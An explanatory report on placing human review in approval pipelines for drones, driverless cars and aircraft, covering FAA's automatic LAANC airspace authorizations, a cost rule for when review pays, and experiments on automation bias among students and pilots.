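# Where human review should sit in approval pipelines for autonomous vehicles and aircraft

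## What an approval pipeline is and where a person can review it

An approval pipeline is the series of steps by which an authority or a company permits or refuses a design, an operator, a flight or a manoeuvre. Driverless cars, drones and automated aircraft functions all pass through one. Officials and engineers used to make every decision in these pipelines, but software now makes or drafts some of them. Human review is a step at which a person can change the outcome, before or after it takes effect, so a signature that nobody has the power to withhold does not count.

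### Four kinds of approval

A manufacturer must have a new airliner's design approved before it can sell the aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants this approval as a type certificate, after its staff have examined the proposed design, the manufacturer's methods for showing that it meets the rules, and the results of ground and flight tests. This takes five to nine years for a new type and three to five for an amended one, according to the FAA's *How Does the FAA Certify Aircraft?* (2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows five years for large aircraft, which can be extended, according to its web page *Aircraft certification*. That gives reviewers time to request further tests, more than once if necessary, and study the results. The long review is justified because the certificate covers every aircraft built to the design, so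 a fault that reviewers miss would be present in all of them.

Operator approval permits a company or a person to carry out a kind of operation. For example, a firm that wants to inspect pipelines with drones that fly out of the pilot's sight needs a waiver or an exemption, because US rules normally require the pilot to keep the drone in view. Regulators have sometimes issued these, but the process has lagged, according to the engineer Agamemnon Crassidis in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule*. A planned rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine, but it was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The drones aren't flying while an official reviews the operator, so a review that takes weeks or months costs money but does little other harm.

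Approval can also apply to a single flight or trip. Controllers guide traffic through the airspace around airports and above cities. Crassidis notes that a drone pilot needs FAA authorization for any flight in that airspace, and that the authorization also dictates the path. The time to decide runs from the request to the planned take-off. That may be a week for a survey of farmland, or an hour if a storm has just taken the roof off a school.

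The last point at which a person can review a decision is during the manoeuvre itself. Suppose a driverless car stops behind a delivery van and can pass it only by crossing the centre line. The car can send a question to a person in a distant office, who looks at the camera images and answers. This is called remote assistance, because the person gives information or advice but does not drive the car. The person has seconds, perhaps a minute, to answer while traffic waits behind the car. Delay is a bigger problem for aircraft, since an aeroplane on final approach cannot stop to wait for an answer.

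Who can make a decision depends largely on how much time there is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software that generative models write and test, states that the window for a decision has to be longer than a competent reviewer needs, a condition that also applies to vehicles. Where the window is shorter, the paper proposes setting limits in advance and letting the machine act within them. A person can't approve an emergency swerve as it happens, but can examine the rule for swerving a year earlier, during design approval, with test data available.

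### Where the reviewer stands

A person can review requests at different points in the same pipeline. Suppose an office receives requests for single drone flights. An official might decide every request, so each pilot would have to wait for a person. Or software might grant the ordinary requests and send an official only those that meet a *trigger*, a condition that moves a case from automatic handling to a person, such as a planned height above a set limit near a runway. Passing a case from software to a person, or from a junior official to a senior one, is called *escalation*. The official could also watch the grants on a screen as they are made, with the power to stop them. Or the official could read the grants a week later and revoke an operator's permission, which may prevent future flights but comes too late to stop those already flown.

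The literature on AI usually uses fewer labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common set. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches such labels to risk, so that a person supervises low-risk systems from on the loop and is actively involved in medium- and high-risk ones. One of its on-the-loop examples is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags the ones it cannot handle.

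That example shows why "on the loop" is too broad a term for vehicles and aircraft. It covers both an official who judges cases that software has flagged as unusual and an official who watches a screen and must also notice the unusual cases. The second job involves long stretches in which nothing happens, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists prolonged passive monitoring among the things people do badly. The two arrangements also fail in different ways. If the trigger is poor, a dangerous case never reaches the official, whereas a tired official watching a screen can miss one that is displayed there.

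Gaube and colleagues also classify oversight by how soon it acts. People in a real-time layer halt or correct individual outputs before harm occurs. In a systemic layer, developers review the system's behaviour over days or weeks and redesign or retrain it, while compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. Someone in the real-time layer who keeps seeing the same fault can escalate it to people who can fix it. For example, a remote assistant who answers the same odd question from forty cars in a morning can escalate the underlying software problem, which individual answers won't fix.

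Any process that waits for a person also needs a *default on silence*, which is what happens to a request if nobody answers in time. For US design approval, the default is refusal. An application for a large transport aircraft stays effective for five years and most others for three, unless the FAA has agreed to a longer period, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile. An applicant without a certificate by then may file again. Refusal works well for a paper application but less well for a car in the middle of a junction, where doing nothing until told is itself a manoeuvre and possibly the worst one available. Missing information needs a default too, so somebody has to decide beforehand whether an empty field on a form means refusal, triggers a review, or has no effect.

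### What a machine's answer does to the reviewer

In many pipelines the reviewer sees a *machine suggestion* before deciding, which may be an answer, a rating or a draft decision. *Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong machine suggestion. An official makes this error by approving a drone route near a hospital because the software rated it low risk, although the application shows that the route crosses the helicopter approach. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software raises no warning about a new crane on the route, so the official does not look for obstacles.

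Two numbers describe how a reviewer performs. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong machine decisions that the reviewer detects and corrects. The *wrongful override rate* is the share of correct machine decisions that the reviewer overturns. Both are needed to judge a reviewer, because an official who refuses everything catches every wrongful approval but also overturns every correct one. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as what psychologists call a signal detection task, in which a person must tell a faint signal from noise. The catch rate corresponds to the rate of hits in such a task, and the wrongful override rate to the rate of false alarms.

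A reviewer's catch rate can also change over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation wears down the abilities that oversight needs. People who approve prompt after prompt stop reading them, people who see an answer first tend to agree with it, and skills fade without practice. This is a position paper about software agents, so it describes a possible mechanism but gives no catch rate for a control room, which has to come from experiments. A workplace can measure its own rate with the method in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is to slip known faults into the queue and count how many the reviewers find. The same paper gives a warning sign that is easier to check, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors.

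### When review pays

A simple rule for deciding whether to include a review step uses the catch rate, *d*, and the wrongful override rate, *f*. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong in a given case, *L* the loss if that error stands, *M* the loss from a wrongful override, and *c* the loss from the review itself, including delay.

A reviewer does good only when the machine is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *p·d* and saves *L*. The reviewer does harm when the machine is right and the reviewer overturns it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)·*f* and loses *M*. The cost *c* falls on every case. So review pays when

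*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f·M*

In an example with invented numbers, the machine is wrong in one case in a hundred (*p* = 0.01), and each uncorrected error causes a loss of 100,000. The reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors (*d* = 0.8) and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of good decisions (*f* = 0.02), at a loss of 1,000 each. A review costs 100. The expected gain per case from review is 0.01 × 0.8 × 100,000 = 800, almost seven times the expected cost of 100 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 119.8.

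If automation bias cuts the catch rate to 0.1 and everything else stays the same, the gain from review drops to 100, which is less than its cost of 119.8. The break-even catch rate is just under 0.12. An organisation chart would not show this change, because the same person still signs the same number of decisions.

A trigger can make the weak reviewer useful by raising *p*, the share of machine decisions that are wrong, among the requests sent for review. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the machine decides 100 of 10,000 requests wrongly, and that a trigger flags 1,000 requests, including 70 of the wrong ones. Then *p* is 0.07 among the flagged requests and about 0.0033 among the rest.

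| Requests reviewed (invented numbers) | *p* | *d* | Gain per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, alert reviewer | 0.01 | 0.8 | 800 | 119.8 |
| All, reviewer with strong automation bias | 0.01 | 0.1 | 100 | 119.8 |
| Flagged only, same biased reviewer | 0.07 | 0.1 | 700 | 118.6 |
| Unflagged only, same biased reviewer | 0.0033 | 0.1 | 33 | 119.9 |

Reviewing the flagged requests is worth its cost even with the poor catch rate, but the biased reviewer finds only 7 of the 70 errors in the flagged pile, so 93 of the original 100 go through. The rule compares review with no review, so a review step can pass it and still leave a pipeline that nobody should trust. Raising the catch rate is often the better investment. Across all requests, raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.8 is worth 700 per case, seven times the cost of the review.

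The values in the formula differ greatly between the four kinds of approval. For an airliner design, *L* is enormous and one review serves a whole fleet, so review is nearly always worthwhile, and the current dispute is over who should do it and on what evidence. For a manoeuvre, delay matters most. If a stopped car blocks an ambulance and *c* rises from 100 to 1,000, review is not worthwhile even with the alert reviewer in the example (800 against 1,019.8).

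### Where the rule comes from

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide is older than driverless cars. It grew out of machines for reading printed characters, which could either name a character or reject it. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for rejecting and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. A machine that rejects more characters makes fewer errors, so its designers have to decide how many rejections they will accept to avoid one error.

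*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates Chow's rule. If an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a rejection *c*, the machine should reject, or decline to answer, when the probability of its best answer is at most 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the machine should answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. The placement rule gives the same threshold for a perfect reviewer, because when *d* = 1 and *f* = 0 its condition for review becomes *p* > *c*/*L*. With the invented numbers, that means review whenever the machine has more than a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. The alert reviewer, who is good but not perfect, raises the threshold to about 1.5 in a thousand, and the biased reviewer raises it to about 12 in a thousand.

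Chow's version uses one cost for everything that happens after a rejection. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers typically hold this cost constant although it may vary in practice, and it differs greatly between a type certificate and a blocked lane. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a more detailed criterion for assigning failure detection to a person or a machine. It includes the misses and false alarms of each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior likelihood of a failure. Their criterion chooses between person and machine, but a pipeline with review keeps both, so the placement rule counts only what the person changes.

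*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tests a rule of this kind for deciding when an expert should check software's predictions of days when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. It assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to a review. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should be reviewed once its chance of being wrong passes 1 per cent, and a prediction of "too warm" once that chance passes 33 per cent. Flight permits are closely analogous, because a flight wrongly granted usually does more damage than one wrongly refused. A machine's approvals should therefore go to a person at a much lower level of doubt than its refusals. A pipeline that lets people appeal against refusals but lets approvals through unreviewed puts human review in the wrong place for safety.

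Yu and colleagues also found that a more sophisticated trigger for expert review can cost more than a simple one. Their estimator, which combined six groups of signals, ranked likely errors slightly better than the software's plain confidence did. But the estimator sent 44 per cent of days to the expert and cost 0.567 units a day, while the plain confidence rule sent 31 per cent and cost 0.416. The study covered one river and one task, and its costs were illustrative.

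### What the rule leaves out

The formula leaves out accountability and legal duties. People hurt by a machine's decision may reasonably want a person who had to answer for it, even if that person catches few errors. But Kandikatla and Radeljić relay a warning that the human in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure that began in the system. This could easily happen to the biased reviewer in the example, who signs all 10,000 requests but has little influence over any of them. Where a law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, an operator cannot drop the reviewer just because the formula favours doing so, as it does here (100 against 119.8).

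The value of *p* is harder to determine. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems and that his rule does poorly when the estimates are far off. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, suggests about 3/*q* clean audits before anyone claims that a kind of task needs no review, where *q* is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. This is because, if errors occur at rate *q*, the chance of seeing none in 3/*q* independent checks is about 5 per cent. For the alert reviewer above, *q* is 0.0015, so about 2,000 audits would have to find no errors. The audits also have to catch more errors than ordinary review does, because an auditor with a catch rate of 0.1 would miss most errors and could certify tasks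 that still need review.

A new kind of aircraft, or a familiar drone in a new city, has no such record. Yu and colleagues handled unfamiliar cases by treating the machine's chance of error as at least one half, whatever its stated confidence, which in practice sends those cases to a person. When they moved the software to ten other river stations, this rule flagged all of the days for human review. It gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only assuming that the experts never erred and never ran out of time. An official reviewing a type of aircraft that nobody has flown also lacks experience, so *d* is as uncertain as *p* in the cases where review seems most needed.

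## Automatic airspace approval for small drones in the United States

Software can now approve a drone flight in the controlled airspace around US airports within seconds, without an official reading the request. The FAA says that before 2017 officials handled all of these requests by hand, which could take weeks. The agency launched the automated system, called the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), as a prototype that year and made it an official programme in 2018.

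LAANC compares the height a pilot requests with a ceiling that air traffic staff have already set for that location. If the requested height is at or below the ceiling, the software approves the flight. A commercial pilot's request to fly above the ceiling, up to 400 feet above the ground, goes to the manager of the local air traffic facility. People therefore make decisions when they set the ceilings, and afterward they review only requests to exceed them.

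### How air traffic staff set the ceilings

The map is a grid of cells, each measuring 30 seconds of latitude by 30 seconds of longitude, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Facility Maps*. A cell is about half a nautical mile from north to south and less from east to west. For each cell, staff at the facility consider whether a drone at 400 feet would affect their operation, then whether one at 300 or 200 feet would. They then enter, in 50-foot increments, the maximum height at which they would accept a flight without being told about it first. If they enter zero, every flight in the cell needs their approval.

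The FAA's *UAS Facility Maps (UASFM)* sets cautious rules for this work. Staff must assume that aircraft are using all the runways for both take-off and landing, even if the airport uses only some of them on a given day. Where two facilities share a cell, the lower of their ceilings applies. The manager must review the map every year, and sooner if traffic, procedures or the airport change.

Software can make suggestions at this stage too. In *A Quantitative Model to Support Automated Approval Processes of Small Unmanned Aircraft*, Lu (2018) used recorded tracks of crewed aircraft to estimate how low they fly in each cell, and offered the results to complement controllers' own assessment. By October 2021 the FAA had a model that recommended raising or lowering particular ceilings. In a feedback form, *UASFM Analytics Model Feedback* (2021), the FAA asked air traffic managers for their opinion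 of the model, including whether they would be likely to override a recommendation. The form contains no answers, so it gives no override rate. A commission error would do more damage here than in a single request, because a manager who accepts a ceiling that is too high exposes every later flight in that cell to the mistake until someone corrects the map.

### Two requests in one cell

Suppose the ceiling in a cell near an airport is 200 feet. Early on Monday, two commercial pilots ask to fly there at ten o'clock on Friday. One wants to film a warehouse roof from 150 feet, and the other wants to photograph a building site from 250 feet. Both use apps from FAA-approved private suppliers, which must follow the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) USS Performance Rules* (2025).

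The first pilot's app checks the flight's place, time and height against the map and several lists of restrictions. It must block certain flights outright, such as any above 400 feet or inside a national security zone. This flight passes, so the app sends the request to the FAA's system and receives the digital confirmation the pilot needs for permission to fly. The facility's manager gets a copy and decides whether the controllers need to know about it. The pilot could have made the request as late as just before ten on Friday.

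The second pilot wants to fly 50 feet above the ceiling, so the app must show the pilot that the flight needs *further coordination*, the FAA's term for a decision by the air traffic manager. Pilots must request it between 90 days and 72 hours before the flight. If the manager has neither approved nor denied the request by seven o'clock on Friday morning, three hours before the start, the app cancels it. A hobbyist could not make this request through LAANC, which offers further coordination only to pilots who fly under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones used mainly for work.

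In this pipeline, only the requested height determines whether a person reviews a request. A beginner with a damaged drone would get automatic approval to fly below the height limit, while a pilot with twenty years of experience would need human review to fly above it.

### What the manager can do about a request

According to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization Notification Capability*, a manager can only approve or deny a waiting request, and may not contact the pilot to process it. If a pilot asks to fly at 250 feet at ten in the morning, and the manager would accept that height only before eight, the manager has to deny the request and the pilot has to file a new one to get approval. The manager can choose a reason for the denial from a preset list, which includes the location, the time of day and a series of lower heights. The default reason is that the pilot should ask again for 50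 feet less. In this example, that would bring the pilot down to 200 feet, which the FAA's map already allowed.

Officials have more freedom on the manual route, where FAA staff review each request submitted through a web portal called DroneZone. The FAA's *Part 107 Airspace Authorizations* tells pilots to apply at least 60 days ahead. If a facility finds a flight unacceptable as proposed, it can ask for a lower height, another time or place, or a call from the pilot at the start and finish. It has to deny the flight only if it cannot agree on such measures with the applicant.

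A pilot who asks for further coordination can attach a short safety justification, but the FAA accepts a blank one. If the pilot leaves it blank, the manager sees only a place, a time and a height, and does not know, for example, whether an observer will be watching for helicopters. The manager can approve the flight without knowing, deny a flight that may be safe, or let the request expire. Suppliers must also discourage pilots from telephoning the facility while they wait, and warn them that a call may lead to a denial. These limits presumably protect the time of people managing aircraft, but they also make it harder to resolve an incomplete request by simply asking a question.

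A pilot may not fly if a request goes unanswered. This default is safe because the drone is still on the ground, but unanswered requests expire three hours before the planned start, so the pilot may not learn until then that the flight is off. In 2019 they expired 24 hours before the start, according to the FAA's *Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability* (2019). Managers now have 21 more hours to answer, but pilots get 21 hours less warning. The FAA aims to answer within 30 days and may take up to 90, yet it accepts requests as late as 72 hours before a flight, which leaves the manager only 69 hours to answer.

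The supplier rules also set defaults for missing data. If an app cannot find the hours when an airspace is controlled, it must assume the airspace is always controlled. The pilot must make some other checks. Apps must display temporary flight restrictions but need not block a flight that would violate one. In Class E airspace, a LAANC permission does not apply when the cloud base is below 1,000 feet, and only the pilot can check that on the day.

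Approval requests include nothing about the drone's history, so neither the software nor the manager can take it into account. *Towards Engineering Fair and Equitable Software Systems for Managing Low-Altitude Airspace Authorizations* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-rotor drone that met radio interference, climbed suddenly without a command and nearly crashed. Its operators grounded it for repairs, but a few days later a different pilot flew it unrepaired, and it crashed. If that pilot had asked to fly below a LAANC ceiling, the request would not have shown the fault. Sending it to a manager would not have helped, because the manager would have seen the same few details.

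### Taking a permission back

Before a flight's start time, air traffic staff can rescind its permission, whether software or a person granted it. The app then notifies the pilot, usually by email or text message. The system cancels the permission only after the pilot acknowledges the notice. Unlike a manager's failure to respond, which stops a flight, a pilot's failure to respond leaves the permission in place, and the facility may then have to telephone. Anything air traffic staff tell the pilot by phone overrides what the app shows.

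Once the start time has passed, staff can no longer rescind a permission through LAANC. They can still call the pilot, who must be reachable throughout the flight, but they may not have long to do so. The *A50 Final Report* from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, lists short flight times among the obstacles to intervention.

A manager who thinks a ceiling is too high can also change the map. The suppliers then have up to 24 hours to load the new ceiling, after which their apps must recheck flights that have not begun. If a flight still conflicts with the map three hours before its start, the app must treat the permission as invalid and prompt the pilot to cancel. Correcting a cell can therefore affect all future flights in it, whereas permissions have to be rescinded one at a time. The manager receives a copy of every permission but only has to decide whether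 to inform the controllers, and the instructions do not require anyone to check that the software was right.

### Turning an exception into a rule

Drones inspecting tall masts often need to fly above the UAS Facility Map (UASFM) ceiling. Two companies, B+T Group and American Tower, had been doing these inspections under a national permission, without having to consult each local facility. The FAA evaluated data from their flights and then extended the arrangement to other firms in *Operations Above the UASFM Altitudes for Vertical Structure Inspections* (2025). The notice took effect on 30 September 2025 and has a cancellation date one year later.

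Under the notice, a drone may exceed the ceiling without the local facility's involvement if it stays within 100 feet of the structure and no more than 100 feet above its top. It must also remain in the pilot's sight, at least two nautical miles from any landing surface, and well clear of cloud. Firms apply through DroneZone, so an official still issues the permission. But if the permission covers a specific area, the official does not have to verify that the firm meets the conditions. If the firm states that it does, the official copies the conditions into the permission, and the firm becomes responsible for complying with them. The official may give such a request only a cursory check.

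The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-spraying pilots, objected while the FAA was still considering the change. It told an FAA safety panel that drones close to towers endanger low-flying agricultural aircraft (NAAA, 2024). Local controllers may know that one of these aircraft is spraying the fields around a particular mast this week, which a national rule cannot take into account. But a facility that gives the same answer to every mast inspection adds little but delay, and the FAA at least had records of real flights before it removed the step.

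### How many requests, and how many refusals

The FAA reports its request volumes in *Supporting Statement A*, a filing that justifies the paperwork it requires from pilots. The FAA counts "respondents" in this filing, with one request for each.

| Requests | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 107, through LAANC | 473,066 | 561,351 |
| Part 107, through DroneZone | 51,477 | 39,929 |
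| Recreational, both systems | 190,012 | 204,392 |

The FAA attributes the fall in DroneZone requests to improvements that let LAANC handle more further coordination requests, which it says rose by 25.3 per cent in fiscal year 2025. It does not give the number of these requests, so the share of LAANC flights that reach a manager remains unknown. The filing also gives no figures for denials or expired requests, and the FAA states that it will not publish data on these authorizations. Its figures for waiting times (seconds for an automatic approval, under 30 days for most exceptions) describe how the system should perform, not the average waits pilots experienced.

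The FAA wanted automation because processing every request by hand would take far more staff. For fiscal year 2026, it expected the equivalent of 26.5 full-time staff to process 43,109 DroneZone requests. That is about 1,630 per person, or six or seven per working day, which leaves more than an hour for each request. At the same pace, the 838,597 LAANC requests it forecast would require over 500 more full-time staff.

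It is harder to establish whether the automatic approvals are good ones. In 2018 the Transportation Department's inspector general announced an audit of the FAA's role in authorizing small drones, including through LAANC, in *Audit Initiated of FAA's Role in Authorizing Small UAS Operators*. That audit does not appear to have led to a published report. In April 2020 the inspector general published a different audit, *FAA Lacks Sufficient Security Controls and Contingency Planning for Its DroneZone System*, which covered data protection and plans for outages but not how often approvals were correct. The placement rule from the previous section requires the machine's error rate and the reviewer's catch rate, and neither is public for LAANC.

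AIN's *Drones Flying Too High, FAA-backed Study Finds* (2025) reports that researchers recorded drone flights around 43 airports, heliports and similar sites. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, at least 573 reached between 400 and 500 feet and 781 went higher, so more than a fifth exceeded the maximum height LAANC can authorize. The researchers did not separate violations from flights with some other permission, though they thought most of those above 500 feet were probably recreational. These numbers are weak evidence about the quality of LAANC's decisions, because a pilot who ignores the limits or never requests approval bypasses both the software and the manager.

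### When pilots judge the same request

LAANC uses so little information that its automatic decisions are easy to predict. A system that also used the pilot's record, the drone's condition and the weather would have to make the kind of judgement that people now make. Gohar and colleagues surveyed pilots and others to find out what such a system should take into account. The survey described each flight request by four factors (pilot, drone, conditions and mission), each with three levels. The researchers chose nine of the 81 possible combinations. Each respondent saw five of the nine at random, decided whether to authorize each flight, and rated how much each factor had mattered.

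The researchers recruited people at an aviation day in South Bend, Indiana, through an association of emergency drone crews, and on internet forums and social media. They received 96 responses and analysed 46, after removing incomplete ones and those with the same answer to every question. The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and they judged short summaries with less detail than a real application would contain. Overall, they gave most weight to the weather and the nature of the mission, and less to the histories of the pilot and the drone.

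Respondents largely agreed about some of the flights but split over a novice's request to inspect a building in good conditions with a good drone. The novice had once lost control of a different drone and hit a house. Eleven people approved the flight, 13 denied it and two were unsure. Five of the 16 certified pilots approved it and ten denied it, while six of the ten people without a certificate approved it and three denied it. The certified pilots approved fewer flights across the survey, but the groups are so small that a gap this wide on this request would arise by chance about one time in five.

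Some respondents did not want software to decide at all. "Don't use AI for this," one wrote. Another doubted that software could judge how urgent an emergency was. Others would accept automatic decisions if a person monitored them and could intervene, or if a person decided on the more complex missions. A few complained that the FAA was already too strict, given how little harm small drones had done. The paper reports these comments as themes without counts, so readers cannot tell how common each view was.

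Gohar and colleagues propose conditional authorization as future work. This third option, besides approval and denial, would permit a flight within set limits. The novice might, for example, have to stay below 100 feet with an experienced pilot alongside. FAA staff can already negotiate such limits on the manual route, but LAANC's managers cannot. The survey did not offer this option, which might settle some of the disagreement, since a pilot who refuses the novice outright might accept a supervised flight.

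### Whose decision counts as correct

The split over the novice makes it hard to measure a reviewer's performance, because calculating a catch rate requires knowing which of the machine's decisions were wrong. If software had approved the novice's flight, ten of the 15 certified pilots who gave a definite answer would have called the approval an error and five would have called it correct. If a reviewer then overturned the approval, the ten would record a caught error and the five a wrongful override. Two pilots drawn at random from the 15 would agree only 52 per cent of the time. A company that tested its software against one pilot's answers to requests like this would get results that depended mostly on which pilot it had hired.

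Human answers are a reasonable standard for requests on which nearly everyone agrees. But a good trigger for human review selects the doubtful requests, on which people disagree. If an agency trained software to copy its officials' past decisions, the software would learn the differences between officials along with their expertise.

Real air traffic managers may disagree less than the survey's respondents did, because they follow common instructions and know their own airspace. Gohar and colleagues suggest that the certified pilots might have approved more flights if they had known more about them. The FAA could test how much managers disagree by sending the same requests to several of them separately and comparing their answers. If the answers often differed, clearer criteria would probably help more than extra reviewers.

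Accidents are a poor substitute standard, because most bad approvals end in an uneventful flight. In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) describe a safety case they are building for an automated flight authorization system. The safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a drone can safely complete its mission in the stated conditions. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, facts that would undermine the argument. For example, a safety case might include the claim that the wind is safe because its current speed is below the drone's limit. Possible defeaters are that the wind is gusting or that the wind model does not account for the currents around tall buildings.

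Two officials who disagree can check the forecast if they have recorded that they disagree about gusts, rather than only writing "approve" and "deny". Someone still has to think of the gusts, and Gohar and colleagues warn that analysts who search for defeaters are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what they already believe.

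## Experiments on accepting wrong machine suggestions

Nobody can calculate an official's catch rate when experts disagree about which decisions were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by using tasks that are artificial but have definite right answers. They build an aid that sometimes gives a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

### Students watching gauges

For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 undergraduates a simplified version of a pilot's job. Each student sat alone at a screen and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. At the same time, the student had to press one button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map and another whenever a gauge went into the red. The session lasted a little over an hour and included 100 scored events.

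Half of the students also had an automated aid, a panel that announced events and displayed the response to make. The aid was right for 88 of the 100 events. For six it stayed blank, and for the other six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right, so students who compared them could tell which to believe.

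Skitka, in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on this research, gives the average scores.

| Events | Number | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 71.85 | 83.03 |
| Aid silent when it should have prompted | 6 | 5.82 | 3.56 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6 (implied) | 2.08 |
| All | 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The students with the aid obeyed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. They missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for the students who had only the gauges and the map. Skitka lists no score for the unaided students on the last six events, where they saw no false instructions, but her totals imply that she counted all six as correct.

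Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, because they gained about 11 correct answers where the aid was right and lost about six where it was wrong. The 1999 paper's abstract says that the students without the aid out-performed the others, but that is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aid does more harm than good if a mistake on an event where it fails is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an event where it is right.

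The table also shows how little these students added as supervisors. Over an hour, they scored 88.67, while someone who followed the aid without ever looking at a gauge would have scored 88. They responded correctly to 5.64 of the 12 events the aid got wrong, a catch rate of 47 per cent, but they also got about five of the other 88 events wrong although the correct response was on the screen. Some of those errors were probably slips rather than deliberate overrides.

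The students with the aid steered no better than the other group and found the work just as hard, which counts against the explanation that they relied on the aid to free their attention for the joystick. They followed it even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time in announcing events and in giving instructions, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent.

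The students may have made errors partly because they had stopped seeing the gauges as their job. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and markers made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) compares this with social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort when they share a task. Adding a second person may not solve the problem, since in Skitka's next experiment students working in pairs made about as many errors as students working alone.

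### Pilots and a false engine fire

Undergraduates participating for course credit have little reason to care about an imaginary aircraft. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues instead tested professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most dials. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight of five other indicators of a fire.

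Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine after a message indicated a fire, according to Aviation Today. In a questionnaire afterward, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' answers matter more than the error rate because they endorsed the researchers' rule just after breaking it. A pilot could reasonably decide to shut down an engine on a reliable warning alone, since waiting to confirm a real fire is dangerous. If the pilots had defended that policy, the result would show a disagreement with the researchers about risk. Their agreement with the rule makes this experiment the hardest of the group to dismiss, although it involved a single event in a simulator.

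The trial cannot show how many pilots would have shut down a healthy engine without any false message. An earlier simulation, published by Mosier and others in 1992, gives a better indication. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes how an automated checklist in that simulation wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots with the automated checklist, 75 per cent shut down that engine, compared with 25 per cent of those with a traditional checklist. The automation therefore accounts for perhaps 50 of the 75 percentage points, and ordinary confusion in an emergency for the rest.

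Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak form, in which people follow the machine without checking easily available contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. A pilot might also look at a normal temperature reading without taking it in. An organisation that makes reviewers open the relevant document may help with the weak form, but this cannot help someone who has already read the document and trusts the software more.

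### A fact the computer did not have

The aid in the gauge experiment was faulty, but many wrong suggestions come from software that calculates correctly and lacks information the person has. Cummings and Guerlain studied this kind of error in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* while helping to design controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy missile that an operator could redirect in flight.

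The participants were 64 engineering students who had trained for an hour and a half and passed a quiz. Each student used a printed table of missiles and targets to choose a missile for a target that had just appeared. Everyone did this twice, once with the plain table and once with circles that ranked three candidate missiles by how well they suited the target. For half the students, the top-ranked missile was the wrong choice, because they had intelligence information that the ranking could not take into account.

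The students decided faster with the rankings than without them, but were not significantly more accurate overall. Those with a wrong ranking chose correctly less often than those with a right one (p ≈ 0.02), and took no longer to decide. Students who noticed that the ranking conflicted with the intelligence might have paused to think about it, so many may not have noticed.

The students with a wrong ranking also had extra information to weigh, so some of their mistakes may have come from a harder question rather than from the ranking. Cummings and Guerlain accept that their test does not establish cause and effect. Even so, they left recommendations out of their next prototype, which would list only the missiles that could reach the target. They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots with accurate computer advice did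 better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse.

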